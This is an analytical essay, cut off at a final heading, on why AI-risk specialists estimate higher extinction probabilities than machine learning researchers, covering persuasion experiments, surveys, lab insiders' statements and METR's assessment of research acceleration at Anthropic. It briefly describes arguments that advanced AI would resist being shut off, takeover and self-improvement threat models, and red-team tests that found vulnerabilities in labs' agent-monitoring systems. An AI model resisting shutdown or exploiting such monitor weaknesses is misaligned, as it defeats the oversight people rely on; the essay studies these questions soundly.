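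In the first round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the page with the argument also listed counter-arguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The main round, with 500 people, had no counter-arguments. In that round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. If the arguments had no effect, chance would still produce an imbalance that large between increases and decreases about one time in fifteen.

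The counter-arguments probably explain why estimates moved in the opposite direction in the first round, but AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see the counter-arguments. It called the exercise "small and scrappy". The change of direction still suggests that a specialist's estimate could depend on which side's arguments they have mostly read.

Of these studies, only Field's survey randomly assigned AI researchers to read different material, giving each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology and were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that avoided artificial general intelligence and existential risk. No group read a balanced set of arguments and counter-arguments.

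Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Those who read the warnings seemed to become slightly more concerned, but the changes weren't statistically significant. Field takes this as a sign that researchers hold worldviews that are hard to shift. Some respondents gave reasons for rejecting what they had read, including that the writer had naively extended a trend into the future.

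But the experiment was too small and the readings too short to show much about the effects of years of study. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field would probably have missed an average shift of less than half a point on the five-point scale. The passages took under five minutes to read, and Field didn't check later whether any change had lasted.

### Whether a change of mind lasts

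The best evidence on lasting effects comes from the 2022 interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML and found the other five through recommendations. Gates (2022) said in a talk that the first email didn't mention the risks of advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. The people who accepted had still agreed to spend 40 to 60 minutes discussing the future of AI.

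Gates presented two arguments for concern, that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers supplied the counter-arguments themselves. Many replied that engineers would test such systems before using them, or that humans could physically stop them. Gates often argued back, for example that a system able to reason as well as a person might foresee the attempt to stop it. The interviews therefore weren't a neutral presentation of both sides.

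In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) reports that 41% of the people who answered a question about changing their minds (24 of 58) said they had. That percentage is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If nobody else in the group had changed their mind, the share would be 25%.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got replies from 82. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Those who had reported a change of mind during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect (correlation 0.49), so the changes of mind they reported probably weren't just politeness.

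These results show that a single conversation can influence some machine learning researchers for months, but not that it raised their estimates. Gates asked whether beliefs had changed but not in which direction or by how much, and never asked for a probability before and after the conversation. Someone who left more convinced that the worry was misplaced could also have reported a lasting effect. Among those who had called the first argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, a smaller share than among the rest. Several impressive AI models also came out between the interviews and the follow-up, and without a comparison group it is hard to know how much they affected the way people remembered the conversation.

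### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. The organisers would invite authors from the main machine learning conferences without mentioning risk, and pay them enough to attract people with no interest in the subject. Everyone would first give a probability for the same clearly defined catastrophe. The organisers would then randomly assign them to four groups. The first would study the best case for serious danger, the second the best case against it, and the third both cases in random order. The fourth would spend the same time on an unrelated AI topic.

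The material should take days to study, since the question is whether sustained study changes estimates. Committed defenders of each side should write it and be able to answer the other's objections. Collecting existing arguments instead could favour the case for danger if, as Nuño Sempere argued, people have put much more work into making that case. Participants would give new estimates immediately, after six months and after two years, in the same format each time. The organisers would also have to follow up with people who dropped out, because those who found the material silly might drop out first.

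Such an experiment is feasible. If individual changes in log-odds had a standard deviation of about 1.25, 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect a tripling of the odds, which is the gap between the median estimates of machine learning authors and summit attendees. Detecting a change a third as large in log-odds would take about 180 people per group, or 720 in all, less than half the number whose answers AI Impacts analysed in its December 2024 survey.

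The most informative comparison would be between the group that studied both sides and the group that studied neither. If the first group's median rose from 10% to about 25% and stayed there for two years, studying the arguments could explain the whole gap without any self-selection. If it stayed near 10% while the group that read only the case for danger moved to 25%, specialists would likely have seen a one-sided selection of arguments. If neither group moved, self-selection would look more likely, though years among worried colleagues might still have an effect that a reading course doesn't.

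### When persuasive arguments are wrong

Even a large, lasting increase in estimates wouldn't show that the arguments were sound. A change of mind is evidence for an argument only to the extent that sound arguments persuade people more often than unsound ones.

In the AI Impacts exercise the difference seemed small. Besides the ten real arguments, some participants saw a decoy, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, though it was also among the three that did least to raise estimates. The argument that experts take the risk seriously did the least to raise them. One reader suggested that it may have pulled estimates down by mentioning a probability of 5%, which was below the participants' own median of 11%.

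How the arguments are presented matters too. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, compares the interviews to therapy and thinks the relationship between interviewer and researcher affects openness to discussion, regardless of the quality of the arguments. At the Harvard event, people who had known only a little about the subject became more confident in their estimates by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but an hour is very little time to find the flaws in an unfamiliar argument.

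Machine learning researchers with weeks to look for mistakes in the arguments should be better judges of them than members of the public with a few minutes. Gates's interviews provide slight evidence that stronger researchers are more likely to accept the arguments. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to have more influential publications. But Gates examined many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and success in research doesn't guarantee good judgement about the distant future.

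The same objection applies to the sceptics. A short list of counter-arguments apparently led many people in the AI Impacts exercise to lower their estimates, and nobody has shown that those counter-arguments were sound either. Measuring how much people change their estimates can't show which side is closer to the truth. The organisers of an experiment could get some evidence on that by also asking participants to forecast AI developments over the next year or two, and checking whether those who had studied the arguments forecast better.

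## Whether frontier laboratory staff know something others do not

Staff at the leading AI companies see unreleased models, internal research data and incidents before outsiders do. In 2026 some of them said publicly that AI had at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. They seem to have known how fast AI research was speeding up a few months before outsiders did. But that lead is too short to explain most of the gap between the estimates of risk specialists and those of machine learning researchers. The gap is years older, and many specialists have never worked at an AI company.

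### Public statements by staff in 2026

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity this decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He described what his colleagues think could happen and gave no probability, so his claim can't be compared with a survey median.

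Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and gave a figure of more than 10% within a decade. He attached no condition to the figure, but he considers present chatbots a low extinction risk. He worries about superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human help. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. International Business Times also gives a range of 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but for a "civilizational catastrophe", which need not mean extinction.

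Other statements come from video testimonies that Palisade Research collected from current and former staff. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters account of them in The Jerusalem Post, gives Neel Nanda's figure of at least 10% for extinction, without a time horizon. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would cure cancer, lose every job or all die. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast".

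All these people volunteered their views, and most of them, with Coxon the clearest exception, work or have worked on safety or policy. Their statements therefore can't show how common such views are among staff. If a company has 2,000 technical employees and only 5% of them give extinction a probability of at least 10%, that is still 100 people, more than enough to supply every testimony in Palisade's collection.

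None of these estimates comes from a survey with a known sampling frame. Bensinger's 2021 survey reached company staff only through contacts. Anthropic has surveyed its own employees, but about how they use its models and how much faster they work. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed one of those surveys in May and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions (METR, 2026).

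### What staff see first, and for how long

The most obvious private information is how well a company's unreleased models perform. Staff also see internal measures of how quickly research is advancing and know which ideas produced an improvement. Anthropic interviewed its own researchers to check that the advances behind its Mythos Preview model had not depended much on help from earlier AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly.

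Staff may also learn of safety failures before outsiders do, but not always promptly. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous requests. According to a blogger's reading of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, so for most of that time its employees knew no more about the problem than anyone else.

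The dates of a few internal facts can be used to estimate how long insiders know something before the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months in which Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR described publicly on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version that METR was allowed to read.

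| Internal fact | Staff knew by | Public learned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model 2" had finished training | July 2026 | 5 November | 3–4 months |
| "Model 3" had finished training | August–September | 5 November | 1–3 months |
| "Model 4" had finished training | September–October | 5 November | up to 2 months |
| AI might already be more than doubling research speed | 14 August | 5 November | 12 weeks |

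These cases suggest a lead of up to about four months. If Anthropic is now advancing twice as fast as before, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace.

The true average is probably longer, because facts that are still secret can't appear in the table. METR also mentioned a model from 2022 that Anthropic had not released. And engineers know a good deal about a model before its training ends.

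Outsiders could learn some of what laboratory staff knew from public information. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He based this on Anthropic's published claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his calculation.

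Doubling one researcher's output may not double the pace of progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and some progress comes from training larger models. It was hard to tell from public data whether the overall effect had grown much beyond this.

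### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had a chance to settle this question when Anthropic let METR staff examine internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

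METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might understate what its models could do, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

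METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had no confidence in this conclusion.

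The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in its text.

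Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial position, as McCandlish acknowledged, and outsiders can't judge how much of the missing evidence needed to be withheld.

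Critics also question METR's independence, because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR had acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are real weaknesses, but METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

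The objections to the measurement are more serious. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress on open-ended work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look fast. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI released richer data on its own research later in November and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. The doubling METR reported may therefore be specific to Anthropic, or partly a result of the baseline.

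### Testing the private-information explanation

If insiders' estimates are high because of private information, insiders should be better than outsiders at forecasting capabilities over the next year or two. Staff outside safety teams, who see the same models, should also be about as worried as safety researchers. Outsiders who gain access to the information should move towards the insiders' view, and the gap between the two groups should shrink once the information becomes public.

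Insiders have one apparent forecasting success. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent outside forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR's figure of two is right and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the speed-up from AI alone is about 1.8, close to what Anthropic privately believed in August. But at the lower end of METR's range, 1.3, the same calculation gives 1.24, and Greenblatt would have been right. METR also relied on Anthropic's data and index, so its agreement with the company isn't a fully independent check.

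Employees have been less reliable about their own work. In informal polls on Slack, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and individual gains don't translate directly into company-wide speed. An earlier poll had suggested a fourfold gain from Mythos. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher asked Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people had spent answering it.

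Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027 will soon provide a clearer test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%. Suppose Anthropic's staff had put it at 60%. If powerful AI arrives by then, the evidence will favour the staff's estimate over Redwood's by 10 to 1 (0.60/0.06), and if it doesn't, the evidence will favour Redwood's by about 2.4 to 1 (0.94/0.40). McCandlish's summary of METR's findings suggests that powerful AI was still some way off in November, since AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

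The evidence on staff outside safety teams is thin and mixed. Coxon worked on capabilities and was as alarmed as any safety researcher. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as one would expect if seeing more caused concern. But Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood them well. OpenAI's employees presumably see models about as advanced as Anthropic's. If so, access to advanced models isn't enough to cause concern, and the two workforces must differ in some other way.

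METR's own change of view is the best evidence of how inside access affects outsiders' opinions. Its team had doubted that progress would accelerate markedly, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of those who worked on the project came to believe in a rate of about two, though they still disagreed among themselves.

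This is still a weak test of the wider explanation. METR's staff chose to work on AI risk, so they are not typical outsiders, and the two Anthropic employees who worked with them most closely helped them collect and analyse the data. Their published conclusions are also about the pace of progress and include no probability of extinction. A better test would be to give the same access to machine learning researchers who think the danger is small, and ask them for a probability of catastrophe before and after.

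It is too early to say whether disclosure has narrowed the gap. thezvi reports that METR's findings led many people to expect powerful AI sooner but changed his own view only slightly, because he had expected something similar. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of runaway progress who thought the report was "missing too much". The last large survey of machine learning authors is from December 2024, so it can't show whether their views have changed since the disclosure. Risk specialists became more alarmed in late 2026, which could widen the gap even if the wider field became more worried too.

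The age of the gap is stronger evidence against this explanation. The median estimate from safety and governance researchers in 2020 was already twice the median from machine learning authors in 2023. If such information usually stays secret for only months, most of what the specialists had learned privately by 2020 should have been public by 2023. Private information could sustain a gap for years only if specialists kept learning new and alarming secrets. Even then, it would directly affect only the minority of specialists who work at AI companies or hear from people who do.

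### Capabilities and consequences

The secrets revealed so far are mostly about what AI can do and how quickly it is improving. The probability of extinction also depends on whether people could keep control of much more capable systems.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years and, if it does, a 20% chance of extinction in the same period. Their estimate of extinction from superintelligence within the decade is 6%. If they see internal data and raise the chance of superintelligence to 60%, that estimate doubles to 12%, close to Hubinger's figure, although they have learned nothing new about whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

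Over a longer period the same news matters much less. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence will eventually arrive, and who gives extinction a 20% chance if it does, puts the chance of extinction from it at 18%. Becoming certain that it will arrive would raise this only to 20%. The AI Impacts general question has no end date, and everyone in the 2026 summit survey thought artificial general intelligence would probably exist by 2045. Learning that progress is faster than expected would therefore explain little of the gap between those two surveys, unless faster progress also makes a catastrophe more likely once the technology arrives.

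Faster progress might raise the risk, because companies would have less time to find and fix problems. McCandlish says that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. But an outsider who knows the pace can weigh that argument as well as an insider can.

Testing safeguards provides direct evidence about control, and here insiders don't always know more than outsiders. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October employees of METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found several new vulnerabilities both times, which the staff who built the systems had apparently missed.

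Anthropic's official assessment is also milder than its employees' warnings. In its August risk report, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings only from "very low" to "low". This doesn't contradict Hubinger, because the rating is for the company's current systems and his estimate is for what might follow them. His figure rests mainly on argument, because nobody has observed a superintelligence.

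Outsiders can accept the recent advances and still reject that argument. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, grants that many of the latest AI proofs are correct. But he denies that improving parts of an AI system under human direction comes close to a self-sustaining process. He compares the problem to building a living cell from chemicals, where scientists can make many components but can't make them work together. Answering him would take evidence that AI systems were designing their successors without human direction, not more benchmark scores. METR has so far found only some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

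### Selection, money and colleagues

Safety researchers at Anthropic have gone through two rounds of selection. They chose to work on AI risk, and then they applied to and were hired by a company with a particular view of it. If each round favoured worried people enough to multiply the typical odds the group gives to catastrophe by 1.7, the two together would multiply them by 2.9. Selection could therefore explain almost the whole difference between the 2026 summit attendees and machine learning authors, even if no one had learned anything secret.

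Selection by employer could also explain what Coxon noticed about the two companies. The L.A. Times reports that some people left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because they disagreed over the dangers of AI. Answers to Bensinger's 2021 survey also differed by employer. Selection makes Marks's remark about seniority ambiguous too, because the most senior people at Anthropic include founders who were worried before the company existed.

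Money and loyalty probably lower the estimates that staff give in public. Anthropic was preparing in November for what could be the largest stock market flotation ever, and employees who own shares have reason not to frighten investors. Some may also find it hard to believe that their own work is dangerous. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private is consistent with this, though it is one former employee's account. Anthropic did plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies routinely list remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

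Commercial motives could push estimates up. The L.A. Times describes cynics who think that the biggest companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. These motives may influence what companies say, but they don't explain the individual statements well. Coxon had resigned and raised the idea of a temporary ban on increasing capabilities, and Hubinger's admission that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence is poor advertising.

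Social influence is harder to rule out. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI takeover as "a small world", and staff who discuss the subject every day may settle on similar numbers. Ten estimates from the same conversations are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. An outsider can't tell from the numbers alone whether colleagues agree because they have seen the same evidence or because they have persuaded one another.

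The companies could help separate these influences by inviting every technical employee to take a survey. They would ask for the probability of a clearly defined catastrophe and keep the answers anonymous, even to managers. They would also record each person's team, time at the company and use of specific unreleased models. If estimates rose with access to those models among people who had joined the same team at the same time, private information would be the most likely reason. Anthropic already polls its staff on how productive AI makes them, so it could run most of this survey with little extra work.

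## What changed after the capability jump of 2022–2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, the following March. Anyone could try them, so machine learning authors and risk specialists received much of the same new evidence at about the same time. AI Impacts surveyed the authors about three months before ChatGPT's release and again about eleven months after it. Between the two surveys, their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 12 years closer, but their median probability that it would turn out extremely badly stayed at 5%. Their estimates of the probability of extinction rose somewhat in the next edition of the survey. There is no clear sign that the gap between them and the specialists has narrowed.

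### The four editions of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions since 2016, so its surveys are easier to compare over time than most polls. In the table, the HLMI dates and the 2024 date for full automation are from Portfolio. The two earlier dates for full automation are approximate because they are calculated from reported differences between dates.

| Edition | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance that all occupations can be automated by | Median for "extremely bad" effects of HLMI | Median for extinction or disempowerment | Mean for extinction or disempowerment |
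|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | 5% | – | – |
| August 2022 | 2059 | about 2164 | 5% | – | – |
| October 2023 | 2047 | about 2116 | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | – | 10% | 18.3% |

Respondents' forecast dates for human-level AI barely moved in the six years before ChatGPT, then moved sharply earlier in fourteen months. According to the organisers' summary, quoted in IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there’s a chance AI could destroy humanity*, respondents expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the question's wording, and also expected 21 of 32 nearer milestones sooner. The 13-year figure must be for HLMI (Portfolio's rounded dates give 12), and the 48-year figure for full automation.

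A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close together. They were about 105 years apart in 2022 and still 56 years apart in 2024. Quoting only the 2042 date makes the authors seem much surer of rapid progress than they are. But both dates moved in the same direction, so the change after ChatGPT doesn't depend on a single wording of the question.

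Tom Adamczewski tried to deal with the mismatch by combining the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), his reanalysis of the 2023 answers, gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting two such dates instead of a single median. The 55-year gap shows how uncertain the respondents were, but a reanalysis of one edition can't show how opinion changed. Adamczewski also published his code, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, so anyone with the data could apply the same method to the other editions.

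### Why earlier dates need not mean more risk

Expecting HLMI sooner mainly raises estimates of catastrophe by a given date, and the general extinction question sets no date. Someone who is sure HLMI will arrive eventually and thinks it would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe should answer 5% whether they expect HLMI in 2059 or 2047.

Earlier arrival is still an indirect reason to raise the estimate because, as Portfolio points out, the date determines how long governments and developers have to solve the safety problems. But ChatGPT also showed that the progress was coming from models trained on human writing, and a researcher who thinks these are easier to align than earlier kinds of AI might have lowered their estimate. The flat median could therefore reflect two changes that cancelled out, rather than a failure to respond to the evidence.

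It could also hide a small increase, since a median of round-number answers can stay at 5% while many individuals become somewhat more worried.

### How much the risk estimate rose in 2024

The median doubled, but the rise in the mean increases the odds by only about 16%. If a third to a half of the 2024 respondents were asked the general question, and their answers varied as much as those in 2023, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5% to 8% of the time.

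The share of authors who gave at least 10% also rose by less than the medians suggest. Grace and Sandkühler put it between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question, and it was 51% on the pooled questions in 2024, so the increase was at most 13 percentage points and probably smaller. The machine learning field seems to have become slightly more worried by the end of 2024, but its typical member didn't become twice as worried.

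### New respondents or changed minds

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey from a field that is growing quickly, so an average can change even if no one changes their mind. The samples also differ because the organisers added four publication venues in 2023 and the response rate fell from 15% to about 10% in 2024.

Researchers changing their minds explains the shift in HLMI dates better than newcomers joining the field does. Many newcomers entered machine learning between 2016 and 2022, yet the median date moved by only two years. It then moved 12 years earlier in fourteen months. A steady flow of new people would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The four added venues could also explain the shift, although the organisers described the 2022 and 2023 respondents as coming from "a similar participant pool". The best check would be to compare only authors from the two original venues.

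New respondents could more easily explain the rise in the mean risk estimate. If half of the 2024 respondents were new and the rest had the same average as in 2023, the newcomers would need to average only 20.4% to produce the new mean. If only a fifth were new, they would need to average 26.7%, which is much less likely.

Changes in who replied could have had a similar effect. Suppose 45% of the field would have given a probability of at least 10% in both years. The share among respondents would still rise to 51% if these people became about 1.27 times as likely to reply as everyone else. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction in 2023 and also expected HLMI earlier, as AI Impacts reports. If their share of respondents grew, both averages would have moved in the observed direction.

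Following the same people over time would settle whether researchers changed their minds or the mix of respondents changed. Grace thinks some recipients probably remember taking an earlier edition, so some people should have responded more than once. If their answers moved as much as the averages did, changed minds would explain the trend. Reweighting each edition to have the same mix of countries, career stages and venues would be a weaker method. It would remove differences in those characteristics, but newcomers might still differ from established researchers in their opinions about risk.

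### How the specialists moved

No one has repeated a survey of risk specialists' probabilities as AI Impacts has repeated its survey of machine learning authors. The specialist surveys from 2020, 2021 and 2026 had different questions and respondents, so their medians don't directly show a trend.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, are a better record of how some specialists' expectations changed, though they are about dates. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in that year. Its forecasts have sometimes moved later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the scenario was being written. In December 2025, the group's new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later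 than its old one, according to the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

The direction then reversed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models were completing longer tasks than expected. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August.

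Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change on 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

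METR's report surprised them because the version of their August model with the most aggressive forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November, the figure they infer from METR's estimates. They have several possible explanations for the model's failure but no firm conclusion. They fitted the new forecasts quickly to an uncertain measurement at one company, so the forecasts could easily move back.

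Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra also became more alarmed. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. Cotra, who works at METR, said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects the resulting systems could easily defeat humanity in a conflict. Mother Jones, which quotes both, notes that they are married to each other, so their views probably aren't independent.

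None of these statements gives a new probability of extinction. If Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2023, his probability of a takeover within the next year could rise several times over while his total stayed at 22%. Cotra's remark is about what AI could do to humanity, not how likely it is to try. Lifland is "very worried" that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months, but people disagree about what losing control means. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports an OpenAI employee's complaint that some use the term to mean extinction and others something much milder.

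Most specialists haven't gone as far. According to Mother Jones, the consensus among people who worry about existential risk is that the most extreme dangers are still more likely years than months away. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the changes were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already publicly described their faster pace. If he is right, the sudden shift in November was partly a delayed reaction to that information.

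Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. His argument doesn't refute METR's estimate, because he uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures.

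### Whether the gap narrowed

How the gap has changed depends mainly on which early survey of specialists one uses. The table compares each of these surveys with the 5% median that machine learning authors gave in August 2022 for an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The recent gap, between the 25% from the 2026 summit and the 10% from authors in December 2024, is 1.10 in log-odds.

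| Specialists before ChatGPT | Their median | Gap then, in log-odds | Change to the recent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.35 wider |
| Bensinger's safety-research question, 2021 | 20% | 1.56 | 0.46 narrower |
| Bensinger's intentions question, 2021 | 30% | 2.10 | 1.00 narrower |

The 2020 survey is the best starting point, because its question was about existential catastrophe, while Bensinger's was about lost value. From that starting point the gap widened, but not by enough to be convincing. If causes other than AI made up a fifth of the summit attendees' 25%, the recent gap falls to 0.81, almost the same as in 2020. If the authors' 2024 median, which was finely balanced, had stayed at 5%, the recent gap would be 1.85. The most defensible conclusion is that the gap persisted, with no measurable trend.

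These figures all predate the alarm of late 2026. When the AI Futures Project published its November update, the last large survey of machine learning authors was 23 months old and the summit survey was nine months old. If the specialists' median has since risen to 40%, the authors' median would have to be about 18% for the gap in log-odds to be unchanged.

Two smaller polls suggest that the wider field has also changed, at least in its expectations about capabilities. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The poll defined such AI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is an easier standard than HLMI, so these answers can't simply be added to the AI Impacts series. About half of the respondents thought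 that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough.

In November the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The answers were sharply divided, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability at 60–80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give any estimate. The poll shows that some people outside the specialist community give very high estimates, but Omni reports no median, so we can't tell whether such estimates have become more common.

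### What a persistent gap implies

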